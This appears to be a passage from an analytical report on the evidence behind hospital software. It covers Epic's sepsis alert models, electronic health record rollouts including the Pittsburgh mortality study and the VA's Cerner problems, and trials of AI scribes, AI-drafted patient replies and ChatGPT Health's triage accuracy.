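The trial ran from August to December 2019. Researchers showed the alerts for 285 patients and hid them for another 313, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next four weeks, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group.

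Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) overstates the trial's finding in its title. The trial measured days alive and out of hospital, which combines deaths with length of stay, so shorter stays alone could explain the difference. The trial was also small, and it ended early. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director attributes the early end to how well MetroHealth's way of working had performed. Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to overstate the benefit.

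Still, the MetroHealth result is decent evidence that version 1 could speed up treatment. It doesn't contradict the Michigan study, which measured how well the scores identified patients with sepsis, whereas MetroHealth measured what happened when doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. The result may not apply to a hospital that installs the alert without assigning pharmacists or anyone else to respond.

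The evidence on deaths is larger but mostly not randomised. In the TREWS study, by Adams and colleagues, the alert flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the main result was that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19 percent) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, so they may have been faster with patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, or on days when the ward was less busy.

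The COMPOSER study compared patients before and after the alert was launched and found that the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. Nurses received the alerts first and passed about 55 percent of them on to a doctor, which may have spared doctors many of the false ones. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the end of a COVID wave.

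Reviews that pool such studies have the same weakness. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* estimated a 29 percent reduction, but only 6 of its 36 studies were randomised. It used the non-randomised studies as the starting point for its estimate, so any bias in them carries over. It also found a larger benefit from machine learning than from simple rules. The difference could be real, or it could reflect weaker study designs or more enthusiastic hospitals.

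The best evidence on deaths comes from a much simpler alert. Arabi and colleagues tested it in a stepped-wedge trial, published in December 2024, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. In this design, every ward starts without the alert, and the researchers decide at random when each one gets it. They can compare wards with and without the alert during the same months, which helps separate its effect from changes over time. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alert (confidence interval 7 to 23 percent).

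That alert used a simple rule based on the patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. The trial is good evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives when staff have a clear procedure for responding to it. It is weaker evidence for Epic's model, which alerts staff to different patients and at different times, and it doesn't show whether a more accurate model would have saved more lives.

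A higher AUROC might not help patients. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic's sepsis scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering the model as a replacement for a rule-based alert. It accounted for the limited number of alerts staff can respond to, and found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC could do less good than one with a lower AUROC. If a team has time to see only ten patients, the benefit depends on which ten they see, and ranking the other patients more accurately raises the AUROC without changing anyone's care.

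Version 2 is more accurate than version 1, but whether it saves more lives is unknown. No one appears to have published a randomised trial of it, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths.

### What changed after the first wait

Epic seems to have learned from the criticism of version 1. The new version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can adapt to each hospital. Without published outside tests, Epic might have made these changes later or not at all, though it may have been planning some of them anyway.

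Hospitals again adopted the model two or three years before they read independent evidence on it. The outcome was better the second time because the model was better, but hospitals could not have known that from published studies when they switched it on. Epic's own figures for version 2 were encouraging, but its figures for version 1 had been encouraging too.

Published evidence also did little to end the use of version 1. Harris Health in Houston switched it on 18 months after the Michigan study appeared. When Ostermayer and colleagues tested it there, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The University of Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until it moved to version 2 in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. In May 2025, 125 organisations were still using version 1.

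Some of this may have good reasons. A hospital might have found that version 1 worked acceptably on its own patients, or read the MetroHealth trial and decided that a mediocre alert was better than none. Moving to version 2 also takes work, especially if the hospital trains it locally. But it is hard to believe that all of these organisations had checked. The first wait ended in 2021, but the evidence made no difference to patients at many hospitals for years afterwards.

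Waiting also made the second model harder to test. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the team had to study version 2 while staff were acting on it. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they can make the alert look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no clear change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. Mass General Brigham's silent run of version 2 avoided the problem.

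## What the rollout of electronic health records showed

Sepsis alerts run inside electronic health records, and most US hospitals adopted those records without a published test of the product they were buying. They did so years before most hospital AI arrived, so researchers have had time to study the consequences.

An electronic record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, medications and notes. Computerised ordering, often called computerised physician order entry, is the part that can do patients the most harm. A doctor orders a drug, scan or blood test on a screen instead of on paper, and the software sends the order to the pharmacy, radiology department or laboratory. It can also check the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and warn the doctor. Most hospital care outside surgery begins with an order, so a fault in this software can affect almost any patient.

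There was good evidence for electronic health records, but little of it came from the commercial systems that an ordinary hospital would have to buy. Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that serious medication errors fell by 55 percent at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston after it introduced computerised ordering, using software it had written itself. In 2006, a systematic review by Chaudhry and colleagues found 257 studies of health information technology, a quarter of them from four institutions that had built their own systems. Only nine studies tested an all-purpose commercial system.

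### How the subsidies worked

Few hospitals bought electronic health record systems until the government paid them to. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which authorized the payments, became law in February 2009, and the payments began in 2011. The table gives ONC's figures for the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with at least a basic system.

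| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic record |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% |
| 2009 | 12.2% |
| 2010 | 15.6% |
| 2011 | 27.6% |
| 2012 | 44.4% |
| 2013 | 59.4% |
| 2014 | 75.5% |
| 2015 | 83.8% |

A basic electronic record had to include medication ordering and doctors' notes, but a hospital counted as having adopted one even if only one unit used it. Adoption rose by about 3 percentage points a year before the HITECH Act payments and by almost 14 a year afterwards. Some of the faster growth would probably have happened without the payments. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that were eligible for the money with those that were not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Yearly growth rose from 3.2 to 14.2 points in eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points in ineligible ones.

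Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, calculated a hospital's first payment as follows:

payment = ($2,000,000 + $200 × discharges from the 1,150th to the 23,000th) × Medicare's share of the hospital's patients

A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of 40 percent would get ($2,000,000 + $200 × 8,851) × 0.4, or about $1.5 million. It would then get 75, 50 and 25 percent of that amount in the next three years, for a total of about $3.8 million. From October 2014, hospitals that had not complied lost a quarter of their yearly increase in Medicare rates, then half of it, then three-quarters.

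To get the money, a hospital had to buy certified software and report that it was making "meaningful use" of it. In the first stage, doctors had to enter at least one drug order by computer for more than 30 percent of patients taking medication. The second stage required computer entry for more than 60 percent of all medication orders. Hospitals also had to turn on the warnings for allergies and drug interactions. Certification showed that the software could perform the required functions. Hospitals reported some quality measures, but the results did not affect their payments, so a hospital could collect the full amount even if its medication errors had doubled.

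A practical reason for this was that officials can audit a percentage of orders fairly easily, whereas few hospitals have enough patients to prove a change in their death rate. But by 2009 two well-known papers had already described what could go wrong, so Congress had reason to worry about more than whether doctors would use the software.

### Deaths in Pittsburgh

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerised ordering in October 2002. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that the installation took six days. More than three years later, intensive care doctors at the hospital published *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005), which tested whether the software reduced deaths.

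The study covered children transferred from other hospitals, who tend to be very sick. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8 percent). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6 percent). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the second group would have died. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

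The paper also gave plausible reasons. Staff used to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system would not accept an order until the child had arrived and been registered. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) adds that doctors spent longer entering orders, and that the hospital had moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, which delayed treatment. In the newsletter article *Study implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, Carcillo said that if it were up to him, he would call the technology "not ready for prime time," and that such programs needed quality control.

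*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) identified 22 ways in which a common commercial system made medication errors more likely, based on interviews, observation and surveys of staff at a large teaching hospital. Some doctors, for example, took the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked as a guide to the normal dose. Others had to look through many screens to see all of one patient's drugs, so they could miss a duplicate. The study did not measure how many patients these problems harmed, or compare the total number of errors with the number under paper ordering.

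Most studies that counted errors before and after the switch from paper to computerised prescribing found fewer with the software. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, had a pharmacist record errors in a London intensive care unit for 28 weeks before the switch and at four points over the following 37 weeks. The share of prescriptions with an error was 6.7 percent on paper and 4.8 percent on the computer, and it kept falling as staff got used to the system. But three of the computer errors could have killed or permanently harmed a patient if someone had not caught them. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled such comparisons in adults and found that preventable harm from drugs was about half as common with computerised ordering (risk ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Only six studies measured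 that harm.

### The same vendor, opposite results

Two other children's hospitals published results. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) covered the intensive care unit at Seattle's children's hospital, and Longhurst and colleagues (2010) studied all patients except obstetric ones at Stanford's children's hospital. Both hospitals, like the one in Pittsburgh, had bought their software from Cerner.

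| Hospital | Patients | Months before and after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred in | 13 and 5 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Seattle | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 13 and 13 | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Stanford | 97,495 discharges | 82 and 18 | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The fall in deaths in Seattle could easily be due to chance. At Stanford, deaths fell by 20 percent after adjustment, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

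Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Pittsburgh and the others. A rough calculation from the raw death counts gives confidence intervals for the relative risk of 1.5 to 3.7 in Pittsburgh and 0.55 to 1.2 in Seattle, which don't overlap. Another study of critically ill children, *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, found an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.32 to 1.57), which also rules out anything close to a tripling of the odds of death.

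How each hospital installed the software could explain much of the difference. The Seattle hospital prepared standard sets of orders so doctors could enter a whole treatment quickly. It let staff get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and it told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited lessons from earlier implementation problems. Their paper was published in July 2006 and covered 13 months of follow-up, so the hospital must have switched on its system before the Pittsburgh paper appeared in December 2005. If those lessons came from Pittsburgh, the Seattle staff learned them through personal contact, well before other hospitals could read about them.

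The software may not have raised the death rate in Pittsburgh. All of these studies were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospital could explain the results, as in the COMPOSER sepsis study. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) made this objection in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter to the journal. They pointed out that the hospital had changed its procedures along with its software. For instance, it moved the drugs to the pharmacy, but a hospital could install the software and still keep them at the bedside.

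The periods compared were also badly matched. Pittsburgh's five months with the new system ran through the winter, when children get more serious infections, while the earlier 13 months covered every season. Five months is also short enough that staff may have been learning the system for most of it. Stanford's comparison period went back to 2001, and children's hospitals improved in many ways between then and 2009.

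Who did the research may also matter. The lead researchers in Seattle and at Stanford had helped run the projects they evaluated, while the Pittsburgh team were doctors who had to use the new system. None of them worked for Cerner, so all three papers meet the main definition of a published evaluation. But a hospital is less likely to write up a project that went badly, which makes the Pittsburgh paper unusual.

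A better design would have switched on the software in different units at random times, as the Saudi sepsis trial did. This would have been awkward, because a patient who moved between units would have had some orders on paper and some on the computer. But the HITECH payments could have funded such trials at dozens of hospitals.

### What happened nationally

*Adverse Inpatient Outcomes During the Transition to a New Electronic Health Record System* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jha, 2016) compared 17 US hospitals that switched to new records on a known date with 399 nearby hospitals that did not. This comparison controls for the effects of winter and for general improvements in care. In the 90 days after the switch, deaths, readmissions and safety incidents among Medicare patients did not change significantly more in the 17 hospitals than in the others. A disaster like Pittsburgh's therefore wasn't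 typical. With only 17 hospitals that switched, the study could still have missed a small average effect or a large one at a single hospital.

Over longer periods, the evidence suggests a modest benefit. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) used national data for 2008 to 2013. Each electronic record function that a hospital already had at the start was associated with a 30-day death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, but this difference shrank by 0.09 points a year. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. Records may therefore have done some harm or nothing at first and helped later, once staff had learned to use them. However, hospitals that bought records early differ from others in many ways, and adjustment may not account for all of those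 differences.

*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital* collected 54 results from around the world. Deaths fell significantly in 23 of them, rose significantly in two, and did not change significantly in 29. Counting results gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one, but these results are consistent with a benefit that varies a lot between places.

Tests with invented patients explain part of this variation. A hospital enters dangerous orders for these patients, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic, and records whether the software displays a warning. In 62 US hospitals that volunteered for such a test, the software caught only 53 percent of the orders that would have killed a real patient (Metzger et al., 2010). For orders that would have caused other serious harm, the share ranged from 10 percent at the worst hospital to 82 percent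 at the best.

Hospitals choose which warnings to switch on, so two hospitals with the same product can get very different scores. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) found that the average score rose from 54 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2018. After more than $30 billion in federal payments to hospitals and doctors, the software still mishandled about a third of the test orders. The hospitals tested were again volunteers, and others may well have done worse.

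The test takes a few hours and needs no real patients. The government could have made it a condition of payment from the start, which would have answered the objection that safety is too hard to audit.

### The Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest health systems in the United States and had used its own record system for more than 30 years. In 2018 it signed a contract for a new one with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The new system went live in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020. Hospitals had used Cerner's records for decades by then, so the product should have been safe if experience elsewhere were enough to make it so.

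*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, describes one of the worst faults. A doctor ordering a scan or a follow-up visit picked a destination from a menu. If the system didn't recognise the destination for that kind of order, it sent the order to a holding area that staff did not know about. To the doctor, the order appeared to have gone through. By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone missing this way.

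VA staff reviewed what had happened to the patients and classified 149 adverse events. Two were major, 52 were moderate, and 95 were minor, meaning no injury. In one of the major cases, a homeless man at risk of suicide never got a follow-up psychiatric appointment. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was hospitalized.

The department's deputy secretary disputed the report. He argued that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled, and that the inspector general should have excluded radiology orders, which made up 77 percent of the unfilled ones, and compared the new system with the old one. The inspector general replied that the old system had warned the doctor and refused to accept such an order, which is a convincing answer about this particular fault. But the deputy secretary had a point about comparison, because we can't tell from 149 adverse events whether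 patients were worse off overall than under the old system, which had its own faults.

VA OIG found mentions of the holding area on a Cerner user forum from 2014, before any veteran depended on it, but no sign that the company had told the department anything useful about it before the Spokane launch. Department staff filed the first complaint about lost orders four days after that launch, and in late 2021 they told senior leaders about harm to patients. The department then launched the system at four more sites between March and June 2022. VA OIG published its report that July, 21 months after Spokane went live and too late for the public to object to any of the four later launches.

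At one of those sites, in Columbus, Ohio, a patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks after missing an appointment. VA OIG found that a system error had kept the missed appointment off the list for rescheduling, though nobody can know whether a phone call would have saved him. It also found that the hospital had started using the system despite pharmacy problems that the department already knew about. By February 2024, federal watchdogs were warning of possible mistakes in the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients (Shane, 2024, *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA’s health records system*).

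The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped new launches in April 2023, except at one hospital it shares with the military, and resumed them in 2026. Thirteen sites went live within six months, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The first six had taken three and a half years. The department plans 26 more in 2027 and wants to finish all of its roughly 170 sites by 2031, which would require about 31 a year after 2027.

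The system shows signs of improvement. GAO reports that the four Michigan hospitals in this group are generally meeting their targets, according to the department's own data. GAO has also verified launches without serious unresolved test failures. Alaska News' *White House lists Alaska among five states* (2026) reports that in Anchorage, which went live on 24 October, all but 537 of more than 137,000 prescription records transferred correctly. Staff also checked about 40 mental health referrals on the first day and found four missing. With a sample that small, the true share missing could be from about 3 to 24 percent.

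But VA still has no independent assessment of how well the system works in actual use. GAO asked for one in 2023, and Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, told Congress in September that VA had no plans for one. A survey of users at the new sites was unfinished in November. By then, an association of VA doctors and dentists had asked for a pause and independent safety reviews, according to Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system rollouts*. It seems unwise to double the pace of launches before finding out what the staff at the last 13 sites think.

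### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hospitals adopted electronic health records and AI models in a similar way. A few hospitals with strong research departments built their own systems and published good results, and then many others bought commercial products with little published evidence behind them. Electronic records arguably had better evidence at the start, because Brigham's trial of the idea came out more than a decade before the subsidies. Few of the AI models that hospitals use had anything comparable.

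Maw, Pandita and Burden, in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (2026), draw on this history to argue that AI's effects will depend on how well hospitals implement it. They attribute the harms of electronic records largely to poor design and implementation rather than to the technology's potential. The contrast between Pittsburgh and Seattle supports their argument. It also means that a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the same software will perform at another, because patients are affected by both the software and how the hospital implements it.

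Hospitals can abandon an AI model more easily than an electronic health record system. They can switch off a sepsis alert in an afternoon, but returning to paper or an old record system is difficult, and the money involved makes stopping harder still. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the department's estimate for its whole project as $56.5 billion. Late evidence is therefore more useful for an AI model than for a record system, provided that hospitals act on it, which many users of Epic's first sepsis model did not.

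Faults in ordering software are also easier to find than faults in prediction models. A lost order stays in a queue where someone can eventually count it and re-enter it, and testers know in advance that the software should flag a drug the patient is allergic to. When a prediction model gives a sick patient a low score, nothing marks the mistake. Researchers have to wait to see who gets sick and then agree on a definition of the illness, and for sepsis the choice of definition alone can change the results a great deal.

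The comparison with language models is weakest on how long evidence stays useful. Vendors update record systems and hospitals change the settings, but the systems still have to send each order to the right place. The holding area that users discussed in 2014 was still losing orders in 2022, so a study published in 2014 would still have helped the department eight years later. Makers of language models often retire a version within a year or two, and its replacement can make different mistakes. Pittsburgh's experience took three years to reach a journal, and hospitals still had time to learn from it. A study of a language model that took as long would probably describe software that no hospital still runs.

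## Generative AI in hospitals since 2023

Between 2024 and 2025, US hospitals adopted generative AI without a subsidy, about twice as fast as they had adopted electronic records when HITECH payments subsidized them. Generative AI products write text instead of calculating a risk score. Researchers can't calculate an AUROC for a clinic note, so they have had to decide what to measure, and many early studies measured how long clinicians spent on notes.

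### How long each product waited

Months in the table are calendar months, counted up to December 2026. ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, has its own row because it is a separate product with an exact launch date. A small or obscure trial may exist where an entry reads "None known".

| Product | First routine use | Wide use | Earliest known peer-reviewed evaluation | Earliest known randomised trial | Gap to evaluation | Gap to trial |
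|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribes | By June 2023 | Autumn 2024 | February 2024 | November 2025 | At least 8 | At least 29 |
| Drafted replies to patients | April 2023 or later | September 2024 | March 2024 | None known | At most 11 | Open, at least 27 |
| Speech-to-text built on Whisper | 2023 | October 2024 | June 2024 | None known | 6 to 17 | Open, at least 36 |
| Chatbots answering clinicians' questions | December 2022 or later | By March 2026 | October 2023 | October 2024 | At most 10 | At most 22 |
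| Chatbots answering the public's health questions | December 2022 | 2023 | February 2023 | February 2026 | 2 | 38 |
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | None known | 1 | Open, at least 11 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Stanford, UC San Diego and UW Health began piloting Epic's AI-drafted replies in April 2023, so routine use probably started later. The New York Times reported that more than 150 health systems were using the drafts by September 2024. OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, reached hospitals inside other companies' products. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used one of these, a scribe made by Nabla. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but nobody can say when doctors began using it routinely.

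Most of these products were first evaluated sooner than Epic's sepsis models, which went about two to three years without an evaluation. Anyone with an internet connection can test a public chatbot without a hospital's data or a vendor's permission. The first evaluations of scribes and drafted replies also came out about six months before wide use, so most hospitals that adopted them could have read an evaluation first.

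The published evaluations available at the time were often limited. In a February 2023 letter in JAMA, Sarraju and colleagues asked ChatGPT 25 questions about preventing heart disease and judged 21 of the answers appropriate. *Careless Whisper*, a June 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, tested the general Whisper model, not any hospital's version, and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the transcripts.

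### What scribes save in time

AI scribes have the most evidence. The earliest evaluation came from the Permanente Medical Group in California, where 3,442 doctors used one over ten weeks. According to *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, the time these doctors spent on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. But it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among doctors without a scribe, so the scribe may have saved only about 12 seconds a visit.

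Two randomised trials followed in NEJM AI at the end of 2025. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 UCLA doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla's scribe or no scribe for two months. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the control group (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent). The reduction with DAX was 1.7 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that Nabla is better. In the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the direct comparison favoured Nabla by 7.8 percent (confidence interval 0.1 to 15.5 percent).

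The UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, but the trial measured time across all visits. If Nabla's whole 9.5 percent saving came from the 29.5 percent of visits where doctors used it, the saving in those visits was about 32 percent. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reported a similar saving of 28 percent, but it compared visits in which doctors chose to use the scribe with visits in which they did not, and they may have chosen the simpler ones.

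The other trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive Abridge's scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week period. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives the main results as 20 percent less burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours.

The saving in after-hours work is doubtful. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that scaling everyone's data to an eight-hour day created some extreme values. When they dropped the top 3 percent of observations, the after-hours saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in time spent on notes held up in a similar check. The fall in burnout is harder to judge because clinicians knew whether they had a scribe when they filled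 in the survey.

UW Health expanded the scribe from 66 clinicians to more than 550 only after its trial. No randomised trial of scribes appears to have been published in 2026, but the largest controlled comparison was. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom got a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change among clinicians without a scribe from the change among those with one.

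| Outcome | Effect of getting a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the record, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Time on notes, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| Work outside working hours, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |

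The result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the unadjusted averages, time on notes fell by 0.11 hours among clinicians with a scribe and rose by 0.11 hours among the rest, so half of the difference of about 13 minutes comes from other clinicians getting slower. The estimate is right only if the scribe users would also have slowed down without the scribe. That is plausible because time on notes had mostly followed the same trend in both groups before, but the scribe users at four of the five centres had volunteered and may have differed in other ways.

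Clinicians saved more time on notes than in the health record overall, so they seem to have spent a few of the saved minutes on other work in the record, perhaps checking the drafts. About a third of those with an AI scribe used it in at least half of their visits, and this group saved 27.3 minutes on notes. The result combines three products at different stages of development, and the estimates are most reliable for the first five months of use.

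Reviews that pool studies of AI scribes give different estimates of the benefit. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis in which scribes reduced documentation workload by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect, but the studies were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that includes no benefit. It ranks the two randomised trials as the best evidence. Clinicians who use a scribe regularly probably save about 10 to 20 minutes a day.

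### What scribes get wrong

The trials provide less evidence about the accuracy of notes than about the time saved writing them. Doctors at UCLA occasionally reported "clinically significant inaccuracies," and there was one mild adverse event. The reports of inaccuracies leave out any errors the doctors missed.

UW Health had 7,966 notes scored for quality, apparently by a language model. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Scores with that average can vary this much only if some are below 3. The average does not show these low-scoring notes, which are the ones that matter for safety.

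Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, RT Magazine reports. The comparison was demanding for the scribes, because clinicians probably take more care over a note for a study than over one at the end of a full clinic. *For the record*, a review from September 2026, found the wider evidence mixed, with reviewers often preferring the AI's notes. Reviewers may also be rewarding good prose, and a fluent note can score highly for organisation while leaving out an important symptom.

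Comparing each note with the conversation is a better way to find errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues did this for three commercial scribes in an August 2026 preprint covering 142 consultations, some of them staged. They found errors in one note in three, by their own way of counting them. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one case in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but the scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

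AI scribes sometimes make errors that a human typist would be unlikely to make. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described past cancer treatment.

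The cardiologists caught these, but a study of ordinary dictation software suggests that doctors in general may not be very good at catching errors. In Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists*, the software got 7.4 percent of words wrong. Professional transcriptionists cut that to 0.4 percent, and the doctors' own review then cut it only to 0.3 percent. Today's scribes usually have no transcriptionist, so the doctor has to catch everything. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying old dictation results to new products, since a scribe also interprets the conversation. That warning is fair for the software's error rate, but the doctors reviewing the output haven't changed.

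### Errors that doctors send to patients

AI-drafted replies to patients are a more direct test of whether doctors catch mistakes. When a patient writes through the hospital's website, the software drafts an answer, which the doctor can edit, discard or send unchanged.

The early studies of AI-drafted replies to routine patient messages found little or no time saved. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The clinicians used the drafts for about 20 percent of replies and took as long to answer as before, but felt less burdened. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with AI drafts spent about 22 percent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies.

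In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), Shan Chen and colleagues tested safety in a simulation. Six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft replies to messages from invented patients and thought 58 percent were fit to send unedited. In 11 of 156 assessments, they thought an unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one that it could cause death. The drafts also influenced the doctors, whose edited replies were closer to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they wrote unaided.

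In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in draft replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors answered invented messages using drafts, four of which contained an error. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

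Twenty doctors is a small sample, and they may have been careless because no real patient was waiting. But errors are probably rarer in real use than in the simulation, and people tend to check less carefully when they seldom find any. Until someone measures how well doctors catch errors in routine use, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor's approval makes a draft safe.

Doctors who put their own questions to a chatbot may not know enough to spot a wrong answer. Goodman and colleagues (2023) had 33 doctors write 284 questions for ChatGPT and grade the replies. The median accuracy score was 5.5 out of 6. Good answers don't always lead to better decisions. Maw and colleagues discuss a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did better than the doctors. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues,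 doctors who had training and a planned way of working with the AI became much more accurate.

Both trials used written cases, and they may not have tested the kind of product that hospital doctors prefer. In a 2026 survey that Maw and colleagues cite, two-thirds of hospital doctors used AI platforms at work, and they strongly preferred platforms built for medicine over general chatbots.

### ChatGPT Health

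OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Nature Medicine published an independent test of it on 23 February, 47 days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether the tool could tell how urgently a patient needed care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the team presented each in 16 variations, yielding 960 responses. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that doctors set the correct level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

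ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency for 48 percent of emergencies and 35 percent of non-urgent cases, and did better on cases of intermediate urgency. These are rates of correct answers, although the abstract gives them in a sentence about failures. The tool rated the other 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

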